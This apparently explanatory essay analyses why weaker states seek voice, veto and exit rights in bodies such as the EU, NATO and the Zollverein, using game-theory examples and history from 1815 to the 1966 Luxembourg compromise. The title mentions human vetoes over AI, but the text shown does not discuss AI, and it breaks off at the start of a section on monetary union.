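# Voice and veto rights as reassurance to weaker partners: the EU, NATO and human vetoes over AI

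## What are voice and veto rights, and what fear do they answer?

Voice and veto rights let a member of an international organisation influence or stop what the organisation does. The weakest is a right to discuss a matter before others decide it, and the strongest is a right to defeat a decision alone. Some states hold rights that look out of proportion to their size or strength. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, can block a change to the European Union's common rules on sales tax that the other 26 members want. Iceland, which has no army, can hold up a decision of NATO, the US-led military alliance.

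One school of thought in international relations holds that weaker states accept close ties with stronger ones because they get rights like these. Here, the "stronger" state is the one that could more easily get its way outside the organisation. France, for example, is stronger than Belgium but weaker than the United States.

### Domination and abandonment

In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) describes three options for a state that has just won a major war. It can dominate other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to build an order that they will accept, which requires overcoming their fear that it will dominate or abandon them anyway.

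Easing one of these fears can worsen the other. A weaker state that fears abandonment wants the stronger one close by, with troops on its soil or money in its banks, but each of these ties gives the stronger state another way to pressure it. Ikenberry therefore finds it puzzling that weaker states have so often chosen to become more entangled with a dominant power. Those that expect its strength to fade might get better terms by waiting.

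He answers that institutions can "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution does inside a country. A party that loses an election under a working constitution can accept defeat because it knows that its losses are limited and that the winners cannot make their advantage permanent. A small state inside a rule-bound organisation may be able to accept a large partner for the same reason.

A veto protects a state much better against partners forcing policies on it than against partners abandoning it, because a veto can stop a decision but cannot produce one. A state that fears abandonment needs a commitment from its partners to act, such as the promise of mutual defence in NATO's founding treaty.

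### Why a promise does not settle the matter

A stronger partner's promise to behave well is hard to rely on, even if sincere, because the weaker state loses leverage once it joins. Before joining, it has some leverage because it can refuse. Afterwards it rewrites its laws, its firms build their business around the new market, its army trains on its allies' equipment, and leaving becomes harder. A promise is credible when the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. By the time the stronger partner has to keep this one, it would lose little by breaking it, and it may have a new government that never made the promise.

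Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, model the problem as a simple game between a strong bloc, which can win any vote, and a weak one. Joining brings the weak bloc a benefit, θ. Once the organisation is running, the strong bloc can propose a new policy that moves an amount x from the weak bloc to itself. If the weak bloc leaves without a legal right to do so, it loses the benefit and suffers a further loss, w, from disruption and a damaged reputation. It will therefore accept the policy as long as θ − x is no worse than −w. The strong bloc knows this and sets x at θ + w. If θ is 10 and w is 4, the strong bloc takes 14 and the weak bloc ends up at −4, worse off than if it had never joined. The weak bloc can foresee this, so it stays out.

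If the weak bloc has a veto, it blocks the new policy and keeps its 10. A free right to leave protects it less. The strong bloc can still take 10, which leaves the weak bloc indifferent between staying and leaving, but no more than that.

The game is deliberately simplified so that everyone knows everything and the strong bloc takes all it can, though Daßler and colleagues accept that norms and incomplete information would probably restrain a real one. The result has an exception. Sometimes a member that quits gains at the expense of those still keeping the rules, and if that gain exceeds what it loses by leaving, the strong bloc must treat the weak well anyway to keep them. Otherwise, the weak will want a safeguard, because they have to plan for the worst. The same paper contains a reply to a stronger partner who takes offence at the request: a state that fully expects to keep its word loses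 nothing by granting a right to leave, so its refusal is a reason for suspicion.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and gives voice time to work. People complain less when leaving is very easy. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and he suspected that the customers most likely to complain had switched to the road. Managers can ignore complaints from people who cannot leave, but a believable threat to leave makes them listen. The political scientist Joseph Grieco later borrowed Hirschman's word for the term "voice opportunity",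 a right, written into an institution's rules, to take part in and influence its decisions.

Officials understood the point about threats well before Hirschman wrote it down. At the 1944 talks that created the International Monetary Fund, the Western powers claimed the larger votes. Weaker countries worried about how the powers might later use those votes against them, and they got a right to withdraw. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, quotes an adviser to the US State Department who wrote that the large voters knew the small nations could leave, and that this "acts as a brake" on how they used their votes.

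If a right to leave can stand in for a veto, exit clauses should be more common in organisations whose members lack a veto. Daßler and colleagues found this pattern in a count of 264 organisations founded since 1944. Exit clauses appeared in 41% of those that decide by unanimity, 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. Founders settle the voting rule and the exit rule together, so the figures show only a correlation. An exit clause can also have an effect without being used. In the game, a strong bloc that knows the weak can leave freely moderates its demands before anyone makes a threat.

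In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) studied 488 withdrawals since 1914. Governments typically left in the hope of forcing changes they had failed to get from inside. They lost money and reputation by leaving, and many came back.

### From being heard to saying no

Consultation is the weakest of the rights. Under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, the allies consult whenever one of them believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. Members had invoked the article nine times by September 2025, five of them at Turkey's request. The other allies must then talk, but they do not have to agree, help or wait. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* records that in 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, supported a Canadian resolution for more consultation, but on the understanding that a country with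 worldwide interests might find it difficult to consult its allies every time, and that in a sudden emergency acting mattered more than discussing.

A permanent seat on the deciding body is worth more because its holder sees proposals early, argues over the wording, and can trade support on one subject for support on another. In the Council of the European Union, where each member state is represented by a minister, any member may propose a vote, but a majority must agree to hold it.

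The seat usually carries a vote, which may be equal to everyone else's or weighted so that some members hold more votes than others. Either kind lets a state support one side, but a state can't block a decision alone unless its share of the votes is very large. The United States has such a share in the IMF, where it can block the major decisions that require 85% of the votes. For a small state, a vote by itself is a way of being heard, and its share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often its vote changes a result.

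One way to stop a decision is through a blocking minority, which a state can form only with others. A qualified majority is a required majority of more than half. In the EU Council it normally takes 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, and a blocking minority is a group just large enough to deny the others that total. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, the group must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop the other 24, even if those 24 fall short of the 65%. A small state therefore has a share in a veto, but it can use that share only if it finds partners.

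The last of these rights is a veto that one state can use alone. Unanimity gives every member this veto, because a decision fails if anyone votes against it. Consensus has much the same effect, because members decide without a vote and only when none of them objects.

A state that would prefer not to take sides can abstain, but the effect depends on the voting rule. In a qualified-majority vote, an abstention counts as a vote against. Under unanimity, it does not block the decision, as the Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* explains. NATO often uses a "silence procedure", which sets a deadline for objections to a proposal and treats silence as consent. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article on reforming NATO's procedures, distinguishes consensus from a unanimous vote because no ally has to vote yes. A government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be the one to block it can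 stay silent, but it must object explicitly if it wants to use its veto.

The EU Council decides about 80% of its legislative work by qualified majority and keeps unanimity for subjects that governments consider sensitive, including foreign policy, EU finances and the admission of new members, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* Every NATO committee, up to and including the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus, without voting.

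### Blocking a joint action and blocking a partner

NATO's consensus rule developed through practice and is not written in its treaty. FOI (2024), Sweden's defence research agency, describes the rule's purpose as general agreement on what the allies say or do in NATO's name. The rule does not cover what an ally does in its own name.

In the Cuban missile crisis, an American decision put Europe at risk, and France had no vote on it. On 22 October 1962 Dean Acheson, President Kennedy's envoy, told President de Gaulle in Paris that the United States was about to blockade Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. Acheson said that Kennedy had given up the idea of bombing the missile sites partly because the European allies would have run a high risk of reprisals. De Gaulle thought the Soviet Union would most likely respond to a blockade somewhere other than Cuba, in particular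 in Berlin. According to the French minutes, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), de Gaulle did not object to the blockade, but he called Kennedy's letter "a notification and not a consultation" because Kennedy had already decided.

That night Acheson briefed the North Atlantic Council. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, written by a CIA officer who travelled with him, reports sharp words only about a separate matter. The Belgian ambassador had heard on the radio that NATO's American commander had put all NATO forces on alert on his own authority, and he asked whether the Council did not exist for just such matters. His Dutch colleague agreed and said that even the small powers needed to be consulted. The radio report was wrong, both men withdrew their remarks, and the Dutch ambassador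 asked Acheson what he wished them to do. The ambassadors had defended their say over NATO's forces but, by this account, did not ask for a say over the US Navy, which they did not have.

In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium used their veto to delay a joint NATO action. The United States had asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. The three allies thought that agreeing would amount to accepting an unproven case against Iraq and would supply a pretext for war. The Congressional Research Service (2003), the research arm of the US Congress, reported that all three sent the secretary general a formal objection when he invoked the silence procedure. The veto protected them from being drawn into something they opposed, but it did not stop the United States and its partners from invading Iraq in March without NATO. It also delayed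 help for Turkey, which had invoked Article 4 and received a package of defensive measures only after the argument.

The value of a veto over joint action therefore depends on what the stronger partner can do without the others. The United States can do a great deal militarily without its NATO allies, but EU members can do very little alone in trade because they have handed control of their tariffs to the Union. Germany cannot set its own duty on Chinese cars, so a blocking minority that stops a change in the common tariff stops it for Germany as well.

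## Why would weaker states join, and why would a stronger one agree to be blocked?

Weaker states have obvious reasons to want a veto, but a stronger state that can get its way alone gives something up by granting one. Scholars disagree about what reason it has to do so and when that reason applies.

### A say in place of domination

The term "voice opportunity" comes from Joseph Grieco, a neorealist. Neorealists start by observing that no authority above states enforces their promises, so each state has to watch how strong the others are becoming. In a 1988 passage that Lieshout quotes in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. He argued that a state will turn down an arrangement, leave it or limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains would be large.

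European integration was an awkward case for this view. The Maastricht Treaty, which came into force in November 1993, set the members of the European Community on a path to a single currency by the end of the decade. It tied France, Italy and the smaller members more closely to Germany, the strongest economy among them. Grieco offered an explanation in two articles, *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995) and *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (1996). He argued that when states negotiate rules for pursuing a shared interest, the weaker ones will seek rules that give them an effective say, because they expect the stronger partner to dominate them otherwise.

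He limited the claim to weaker but still influential states. A state that the others can easily do without has no way to get the terms it wants. Its say also has to be effective, so a right to speak at meetings is not enough if the stronger partner has already decided.

The thesis is more plausible given these states' alternative to joining. Before the euro, most of them linked their currencies to one another in the European Monetary System, which the German central bank dominated. They already lived with German monetary decisions but had no vote on them. A shared central bank would give them one. A state in that position does not give up control by joining, because its stronger neighbour already has it.

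Grieco did not think the idea was entirely new. He pointed to the historian Paul Schroeder's work on military alliances, in which an effective voice matters most to the weaker allies. He also noted that in 1958 Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, had described the first European community, for coal and steel, as a French attempt to limit German power.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, accepts that weaker states usually want to constrain stronger ones. She objects that this does not explain why Germany agreed to share control of European monetary policy. Germany already dominated that policy and had the most to lose.

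She reports two answers from Grieco. One is that German officials had reason to believe they could still secure their main aims, above all stable prices, inside the union. The other is that by the end of the 1980s Germany had come to see some loss of monetary influence as necessary for a stronger European coalition against Japan. She finds neither satisfactory. If Germany could still get what it wanted, she argues, the union did not constrain it much. If the purpose was to compete with Japan, the union came about because of an outside rival and not from a wish to restrain Germany.

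Her replies are not decisive. A state can accept real limits on most of its monetary policy if the treaty guarantees what it cares about most. The two sides can also want the same rules for different reasons, with France hoping to restrain Germany and Germany hoping to compete with Japan. But these reasons are particular to Germany around 1990 and don't explain in general when a stronger state will let others block it.

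### Restraint as an investment

Ikenberry has a more general answer. He compares the power of a state that has just won a major war to a windfall. The winner can use it to dominate other states, or it can choose what he calls strategic restraint, giving up some gains now for gains that last longer. It accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return the other states accept rules that suit it and that may outlast its lead.

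In his theory, the exchange is more likely when the leading state is much more powerful than the others and when the states involved are democracies. A larger gap in power gives the leading state more restraint to offer and gives the others more to fear if they get no agreement. Commitments between democracies are harder to undo, he argues, and this makes them more reassuring.

He tests the theory on three settlements. In 1815, after the Napoleonic wars, Britain was the leading power and sought a general security guarantee, but failed to get one, mainly because undemocratic states could not bind themselves. The Russian tsar's foreign policy was personal and eccentric, so other states could not rely much on his signature. After 1945 the United States was far ahead of other states, and its main partners were democracies. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank,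 the United Nations and NATO.

The settlement of 1919 is harder for Ikenberry's theory to explain. The leading powers were democracies and the Europeans wanted an American commitment, so a bargain was achievable, yet the settlement failed. Ikenberry attributes this largely to President Wilson's stubbornness and to missed opportunities. He may be right, but with only three cases, a failure the theory did not predict weakens it considerably.

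Ikenberry finds voice opportunities in American politics as well as in the rules of international bodies. Daniel Deudney and Ikenberry developed the point in *The Nature and Sources of Liberal International Order* (1999). They use "co-binding" to mean states tying one another down in shared institutions. They also say that allies can penetrate the American political system because it is open and divides power among many offices. A foreign government that fails with the president can try Congress or the press. This gives allies real influence, but it is much weaker than a veto because an ally can lobby Congress and still lose.

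In his account, the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while keeping itself as free as possible, and he claims only that the institutions set some limits on it. His main evidence that the limits mattered comes from the years after the Soviet collapse. The United States then led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries, but its allies neither left nor formed a coalition against it. He also thinks that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less threatening.

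Ikenberry acknowledges a simpler explanation for the allies' behaviour. American power may have been so great that a coalition against it looked hopeless. The absence of such a coalition fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that the allies felt reassured.

### Binding a state before it is strong

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's theory, weaker states integrate with a rising state as a substitute for preventive war. They can see that it will soon be able to overpower them. They could fight it now, while they still have a fair chance, or they could tie it into shared rules that limit how it can use its power later, which she calls institutional binding.

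Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute territory worth 1. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so a war now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. Some years later the rising state would have an 80% chance of winning, and a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining state. The rising state could then demand 0.9 and expect its neighbour to give way. If the rising state promised today not to do this, the promise would not be credible. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it does better to attack now.

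Suppose instead that an institution could permanently guarantee the declining state its 0.4. That state would no longer have a reason to attack. The rising state would keep 0.6, while a war now would be worth only 0.4 to it. Both sides gain by avoiding the cost of war. Her answer to the question she puts to Grieco is that the future strong state accepts limits because it is not yet strong enough to refuse them.

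She expects states to choose binding over war when war would be very costly, when outside allies are missing or unreliable, or when a third power threatens the whole region. The rules should then fix the balance of power as it stood at the founding, so each state's share of votes stays the same however much it grows. A qualified majority can take everyday decisions, but any decision that would change the shares, such as reforming the rules or admitting a new member, needs unanimity. The veto matters most for these decisions, because it stops a growing member from voting itself more power.

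A rising state could still walk out. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni doubts that concern for its reputation would stop it. Reputation may keep states honest in minor economic matters, she argues, but not when they think their survival or their supremacy is at stake. Her theory therefore needs something stronger:

- Members can prevent the rising state from gaining a military lead, by transferring part of its economic growth to the others or by merging their armies.
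- They can make leaving expensive, for example through a common currency or investments that lose their value outside the partnership.
- They can create economic gains that disappear if the institution does. She regards these as a supplement, because firms will not invest across the border until the risk of war has fallen.

West Germany after 1945 fits her account in one respect. It was divided, occupied and afraid of the Soviet Union, and accepting shared limits was the quickest way to regain equal standing with its neighbours.

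Her other case is the Zollverein, the customs union that Prussia and 17 other German states formed in 1834. Prussians made up 15 million of its 23.5 million people, yet each state had one vote in the union's congress, which decided unanimously. The members also shared the customs revenue by population, which favoured the smaller states because their people consumed less per head. Prussia had the stronger economy, but Austria was still the stronger military power, and the smaller states could threaten to side with it. Prussia also wanted to keep Austria out of the German market.

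The arrangement did not restrain Prussia permanently. The same states also belonged to a separate league, the German Confederation, which had a federal army. On 14 June 1866 most of its members voted to mobilise that army against Prussia, which had warned that it would treat such a vote as a declaration of war. Prussia left the Confederation the same day and invaded Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Cassel two days later. It then annexed several of its former partners, including Hanover.

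Eilstrup-Sangiovanni replies that a policy's failure does not disprove the motive behind it. The German states had bound Prussia economically but only loosely in military matters. She adds that the smaller states kept valuable privileges in the German Empire that followed, where Bavaria and Württemberg still controlled their own armed forces. This is a fair defence of her account of why the states joined, but it is less reassuring to a state deciding whether to rely on such an arrangement, because Prussia broke out as soon as it was strong enough to win.

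Weaker states may also have had other motives for joining. Bavaria collected about two million florins a year from its customs union with Württemberg, and almost four million after it joined the Zollverein. A government might accept that offer without thinking about how to restrain Prussia. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni chose two cases in which states did integrate, and she acknowledges that they are not a complete test. A better test would include rising powers whose neighbours did not integrate with them.

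Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Ikenberry both argue that restraint can be a good bargain for the stronger party, but they differ on when it will agree. Ikenberry argues that the best time is just after a victory, when one state is far ahead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that it is earlier, while other states can still threaten the rising state and it has not yet gotten ahead.

### The bargain in numbers

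A small example shows how a veto can benefit both sides. A weaker and a stronger state can cooperate for two periods, producing 10 in each period to divide between them. Without the partnership, each gets 4 a period (its outside option), for a total of 8.

If they cooperate, they split the first 10 evenly. By the second period, the weaker state depends on the partnership and can no longer get its 4 by leaving, so the stronger state can take 9 and leave it 1. The weaker state can foresee that joining would give it 5 + 1 = 6, less than the 8 it would get alone, so it stays out. Without a partner, the stronger state also gets 8 instead of 5 + 9 = 14.

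With a veto in the second period, the weaker state will reject any division that gives it less than 4, the amount each state gets if a decision is blocked. The stronger state therefore offers it 4 and keeps 6. Over the two periods, the weaker state gets 9 and the stronger one gets 11, so both do better than they would apart.

| Arrangement | Weaker state | Stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Staying apart | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
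| Joining without a veto | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Joining with a veto that holds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

The weaker state may doubt that the stronger state will honour the veto. Let p be the probability that it does. The weaker state gets 5 in the first period, and in the second it gets 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Joining is therefore worth 5 + 4p + (1 − p), or 6 + 3p. This equals 8, the value of staying out, when p is 2/3. If the weaker state thinks p is only 1/2, it expects 7.5 from joining and stays out.

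In the second period, the stronger state gets 6 if it honours the veto or 9 if it overrides it. It will honour the veto only if overriding carries a penalty of at least 3.

These two thresholds are connected, because how far the weaker state can trust the veto depends on how much the stronger state would lose by overriding it. Nobody knows that loss exactly in advance. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9, it will be at least 3 two times out of three, which is just enough for the weaker state to join. If the range is instead 0 to 6, it will be at least 3 only half the time, and the weaker state stays out. A stronger state that wants a partner therefore has reason to visibly increase what it would lose by overriding, before the weaker state decides. Once the weaker state has joined, the stronger one would prefer that loss to be low.

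The prospect of losing the partnership can help deter the stronger state from overriding a veto. Suppose the partnership could continue beyond the second period, with the stronger state getting 6 each time. If it overrides a veto and its partner then finds a way to leave, the stronger state gains 3 once but loses 2 in every later period, so two later periods are enough to leave it worse off. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's doubt about reputation applies here too, because a state that believes its security is at stake may not care much about later periods. Events can also weaken the deterrent. *States' Equality v States' Power* (2015), an article on the euro crisis, argues that the response to the crisis upset the EU's balance between states' equality and states' power.

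### What the example leaves out

The payoff a veto secures depends on what happens when someone uses it. In the example, a blocked decision leaves both sides with 4. But many vetoes protect an existing agreement. If the even split stays in force until both sides agree to change it, the veto secures 5 for the weaker state and each side ends up with 10. The weaker state will then join if p is at least 1/2. A more valuable veto also gives the stronger state more to gain by overriding it. That gain is now 4, so the stronger state must lose at least 4 by overriding.

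The example also assumes that the stronger state can dictate the division, as long as it leaves its partner 4. A weaker state with a veto could hold out for more. But even if the weaker state got 6, the stronger one would have 5 + 4 = 9, which is still more than 8, so hard bargaining should not deter it from granting the veto.

Weaker states seem to bargain harder when they can block something important. Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, finds that in routine EU bargaining, states with political and economic leverage get most of the gains, and the formal rules matter less. But when the EU plans a major reform, such as admitting new members, a state that expects to lose from it can obtain better terms by threatening to block the negotiations.

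A bigger omission is that the stronger state could attract a partner in other ways, such as paying in advance. If it gave the weaker state slightly more than 7 of the first period's 10, the weaker state would get slightly more than 8 in all and would join without a veto. The stronger state would then get almost 12, more than the 11 it gets with a veto.

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) write that ordinary members join institutions and contribute to them voluntarily, fully aware that powerful states often manipulate them. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they explained that ordinary members benefit because powerful states contribute more and the organisation's staff have useful expertise. On this view, weaker states may tolerate some domination because they still benefit from membership.

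But payment in advance works badly in a long partnership. Over three periods, the weaker state would need all 10 of the first period's gains to make up for getting 1 in each of the others. Over four periods it would need 13, which is more than the partnership produces in a period. The stronger state could promise later payments, but the weaker state would have as much reason to doubt that promise as any other. So the longer states expect to stay together, the better the case for a veto.

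The stronger state could offer a right to leave instead of a veto. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, the strong bloc usually prefers this because a right to leave protects the weak bloc less than a veto does. The strong bloc offers a right to leave if it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but if the weak bloc makes the offer, it asks for a veto and gets one.

In one situation, the strong bloc would rather grant a veto than a free right to leave. Suppose membership is worth 3 to the weak bloc, but it would gain 5 by quitting while the others kept following the rules. It would leave if it were free to, so the strong bloc does better to keep leaving difficult and offer a veto instead. A veto is therefore most likely when the weaker states bargain well or the stronger one fears losing them.

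Unanimity gives the stronger state a veto too, which makes the rule easier for it to accept. In an organisation where each state has one vote, a large country can be outvoted as easily as a small one. Daßler and colleagues therefore count a state as weak if the others can outvote it, regardless of the size of its army.

In the example, both states would get 4 alone, but a stronger state would normally get more. It will accept the veto, and the 11 that comes with it, as long as it could get no more than 5.5 a period alone. If it could get more, it has no reason to share decisions.

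The stronger state could also make staying out worse for the weaker one. If the weaker state got less than 3 a period alone, it would join without a veto. Prussia did something like this from 1818, when it began charging high duties on goods crossing its territory, which cut its neighbours off from their markets. The rival customs unions they formed did poorly. The historian W. O. Henderson, whom Eilstrup-Sangiovanni quotes, wrote that many states joined the Zollverein only when economic depression "made further resistance to Prussia impossible". They still received equal votes, which pressure alone does not explain.

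Finally, the example assumes that each state cares only about its own total. With a veto that holds, the weaker state gets 9 and the stronger one 11. If the weaker state worries about falling behind, as Grieco argued in 1988, it may still refuse to join. It will stay out if it counts each point of its partner's lead as a loss of more than half a point. A veto that protects the even split removes this problem by giving both sides 10. Neorealists therefore have their own reason to expect weaker states to care about the details of the rules as well as the money.

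### What the argument predicts

If weaker states join because they receive voice and veto rights, and stronger states grant those rights to have partners, the historical record should show several signs of this.

1. Weaker states should ask for votes and vetoes before they join, and delay or refuse if they do not get them. It would count against the argument if they regularly joined without such rights, or raised the matter only afterwards.

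2. Stronger members should have fewer votes than their population or wealth would suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds this in several unions. In the United Dutch Provinces, for example, Holland had more than half the people and a single vote.

3. The more unequal the founders are, the more protection the weaker ones should get. If the stronger state in the example could take only 7 in the second period, the weaker one would break even without a veto. Daßler and colleagues found the expected pattern in the treaties they examined: a wider gap in power among the founders went with more vetoes or exit clauses. According to their statistical estimates in *Insuring the weak*, the chance of an exit clause was above 90% where power was most unequal and the organisation did not require unanimity. It was below 20% where the founders were about equal and did require it.

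4. Members should protect the voting rules more carefully than everyday policy. Changes to the rules and the admission of new members should need everyone's consent even where a majority decides the rest.

5. Weaker members should give up a veto only if they get some other protection, or if they no longer fear the stronger ones.

6. The stronger state should respect a veto when overriding it would be costly, and find a way round it when it would not.

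Weaker states may instead join mainly for the money. If so, they should accept poor voting rules when the payments are large and turn down good ones when the payments are small. This is best tested where a government had to choose between more money and more say, because when a state received both, as Bavaria did in 1834, it is hard to tell which one persuaded it to join.

The timing of agreements can help distinguish Ikenberry's theory from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's. His predicts that a dominant state will offer to restrain itself soon after a victory, while hers predicts that the neighbours of a rising state will seek limits on it before it becomes dominant. Researchers can look for both patterns in Western Europe after 1945, because the United States had just become dominant there and West Germany was about to recover.

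## Did weaker European states insist on these rights before they integrated?

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, whose decisions would bind every country that joined. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux countries) wanted to take part, and had six weeks before the negotiations opened to decide what to ask for.

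### A council to check the High Authority

Officials from the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg met in Brussels on 7 June. CVCE's *Summary record of the meeting between Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg officials* (2003), a translation of the confidential minutes, shows that they discussed at length how to protect their countries. The Dutch could not accept a High Authority that took final decisions without scrutiny by a body such as an international parliament. Baron Snoy of the Belgian delegation wanted an appeal body to prevent the other countries from sacrificing one country to their own interests. He even favoured letting a country refuse any decision it judged harmful to its vital interests and answer for the refusal only to its own public.

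The three delegations also wanted equal representation on the Authority's board, and government commissioners who would follow its work and bring appeals against it. They insisted on negotiating the transitional measures together with the principles, so that each country would know what it was committing to. This is how we would expect weaker states to behave if they thought they would lose leverage after joining.

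The talks began in Paris on 20 June. Time magazine reported that West Germany and Italy were ready to accept the Authority as Jean Monnet, the French official leading the talks, had proposed it. The Dutch were the main objectors and wanted governments to have a stronger check on it. According to Europeana's *Multilateral negotiations*, the Benelux countries were open to an independent High Authority but asked for a Special Council of Ministers in return. The treaty that the six delegations initialled on 19 March 1951 included this council, along with a court and an assembly, but gave no country Snoy's general right to refuse decisions.

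The weaker states asked for a say before they joined, and they received much of what they wanted. It is harder to know whether they would have stayed out otherwise. The officials in Brussels were agreeing on opening positions, which their governments still had to approve, and nobody tested the states' resolve by refusing them a council.

The Benelux countries also wanted more than a council. Europeana's *The Schuman plan* reports that they feared Franco-German domination and therefore called for a genuinely independent High Authority. This was compatible with wanting a council, since a small state could reasonably fear both an Authority that took orders from France and West Germany and one that answered to nobody. But an independent Authority protects a small state by reducing every government's influence, including that state's own.

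The Benelux countries did not ask for a veto over everyday decisions in the next round of talks either. When the six negotiated the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community in 1958, the Benelux countries and Italy wanted the Council to decide by simple majority. Each state would have had one vote, and a proposal would have needed four to pass, so the three Benelux countries could have blocked any proposal together, and with Italy they could have outvoted France and Germany. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, reports that France and Germany refused because they wanted their size to count, and that the six settled on weighted votes, which the smaller states accepted.

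### Refusing a union with a veto

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in June 1958. He disliked the Community's supranational powers, which its institutions could use without every government's consent. In 1960 he proposed a separate union of the six member states for foreign policy and defence. A committee under the French diplomat Christian Fouchet negotiated over it from March 1961 to April 1962.

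The French draft of November 1961, known as the first Fouchet Plan, offered small states complete formal protection against being outvoted. A council of national governments would take all decisions unanimously, so Luxembourg would have the same veto as France. Up to two states could abstain without blocking a decision, but the decision would bind only the states that took part in it.

The Netherlands and Belgium opposed the Fouchet Plan, and the talks collapsed. If weaker states mainly want a veto, both countries should have welcomed the plan. Teasdale (2016) traces their opposition in *The Fouchet Plan*. The Dutch resisted from the start. In February 1961 they refused to commit to regular summits, and that spring they alone rejected a proposal for heads of government to discuss foreign policy three times a year. Belgium stayed neutral until the autumn, when its foreign minister, Paul-Henri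 Spaak, turned against the plan.

Spaak, who had recently been NATO's secretary general, had seen de Gaulle obstruct a joint Western response to the Berlin Wall. He appears to have concluded that unanimity would give France a dangerous veto over any European action. With some majority voting, the governments that supported NATO could prevail. A state that wants its partners to act has reason to worry about their vetoes, however much it values its own.

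The two countries also stood to lose from the draft's provision for a review after three years, which would lead to an organisation centralising the existing Communities within the union. The wording was ambiguous, but the Dutch worried that a political structure run by governments would compromise the Community's institutions. They had good reason to worry, because in July 1960 de Gaulle had given Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, a private note saying that the supranational bodies should be "subordinated to governments". France's second draft, in January 1962, moved openly in that direction. According to CVCE's *The Fouchet Plans* (1997), it gave the union economic powers that had belonged to the Communities and placed the Communities under the union.

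CVCE also reports that France's partners feared French domination of the foreign policy of the six, even though every partner could have blocked a decision. A veto does not make a small state equal to a large one in the discussions before a decision, and the plan had no independent body to draft proposals. Officials on loan from the foreign ministries would have staffed the union from Paris. Belgium and Luxembourg submitted papers calling for an independent executive instead.

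Teasdale cites a different reading by Kevin Miller, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the negotiations and argues that the Dutch cared mainly about NATO. Joseph Luns, their foreign minister, complained that the plan lacked the supranational guarantees that protect small countries, but Miller regards this as rhetoric, since the Dutch never tried to add such guarantees to the plan. The Dutch also insisted that Britain take part, although Britain liked supranational institutions no more than de Gaulle did.

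The Dutch position makes more sense if the Dutch wanted some limit on France. Jean-Claude Masclet, whom Teasdale quotes, wrote that the Netherlands and Belgium presented the choice as a supranational system without Britain or a looser one with it. Common institutions could have restrained France in the first system, and Britain, as another large, pro-American state, could have done so in the second. A small state can therefore see a friendly great power it trusts as a substitute for voting rights.

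The episode is the clearest case of weaker European states refusing to integrate because they disliked the terms. It supports the idea that they will hold out to avoid domination, but counts against the idea that a veto is enough to reassure them. Size does not explain their decisions well, since Luxembourg, much the smallest of the six, was willing to negotiate on the basis of the French text.

### The large state that wanted a veto

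The Treaty of Rome required the Council to move from unanimity to qualified-majority voting on many subjects after a transitional period. As the change approached in 1965, de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from the Council and threatened to leave the Community, in what is known as the empty-chair crisis. He objected to letting what he called a "foreign majority" limit France.

The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. Slapin describes it as a national veto on matters of "vital importance" and writes that majority voting mattered very little until the Single European Act of 1986. The text itself gave France less than a veto. It recorded the French view that ministers should keep talking until they all agreed whenever very important interests were at stake, and it noted that the six governments differed over what should happen if they failed to agree. The veto existed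 in practice because governments were afterwards reluctant to outvote one another.

France obtained something close to what Snoy had suggested in 1950 for small countries, but France was already a member and one of the two strongest. Its weaker partners had been ready to accept majority voting. The compromise gave them a veto too, though they had not made one a condition of joining.

France got its way because it could credibly threaten to leave and because the Community would have been worth much less to the other members without it. The same threat from Luxembourg would have had far less effect.

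### A vote at the central bank

Monetary union is the best case for Grieco's argument, because most members were already following the German central bank, the Bundesbank, without a vote on its decisions.

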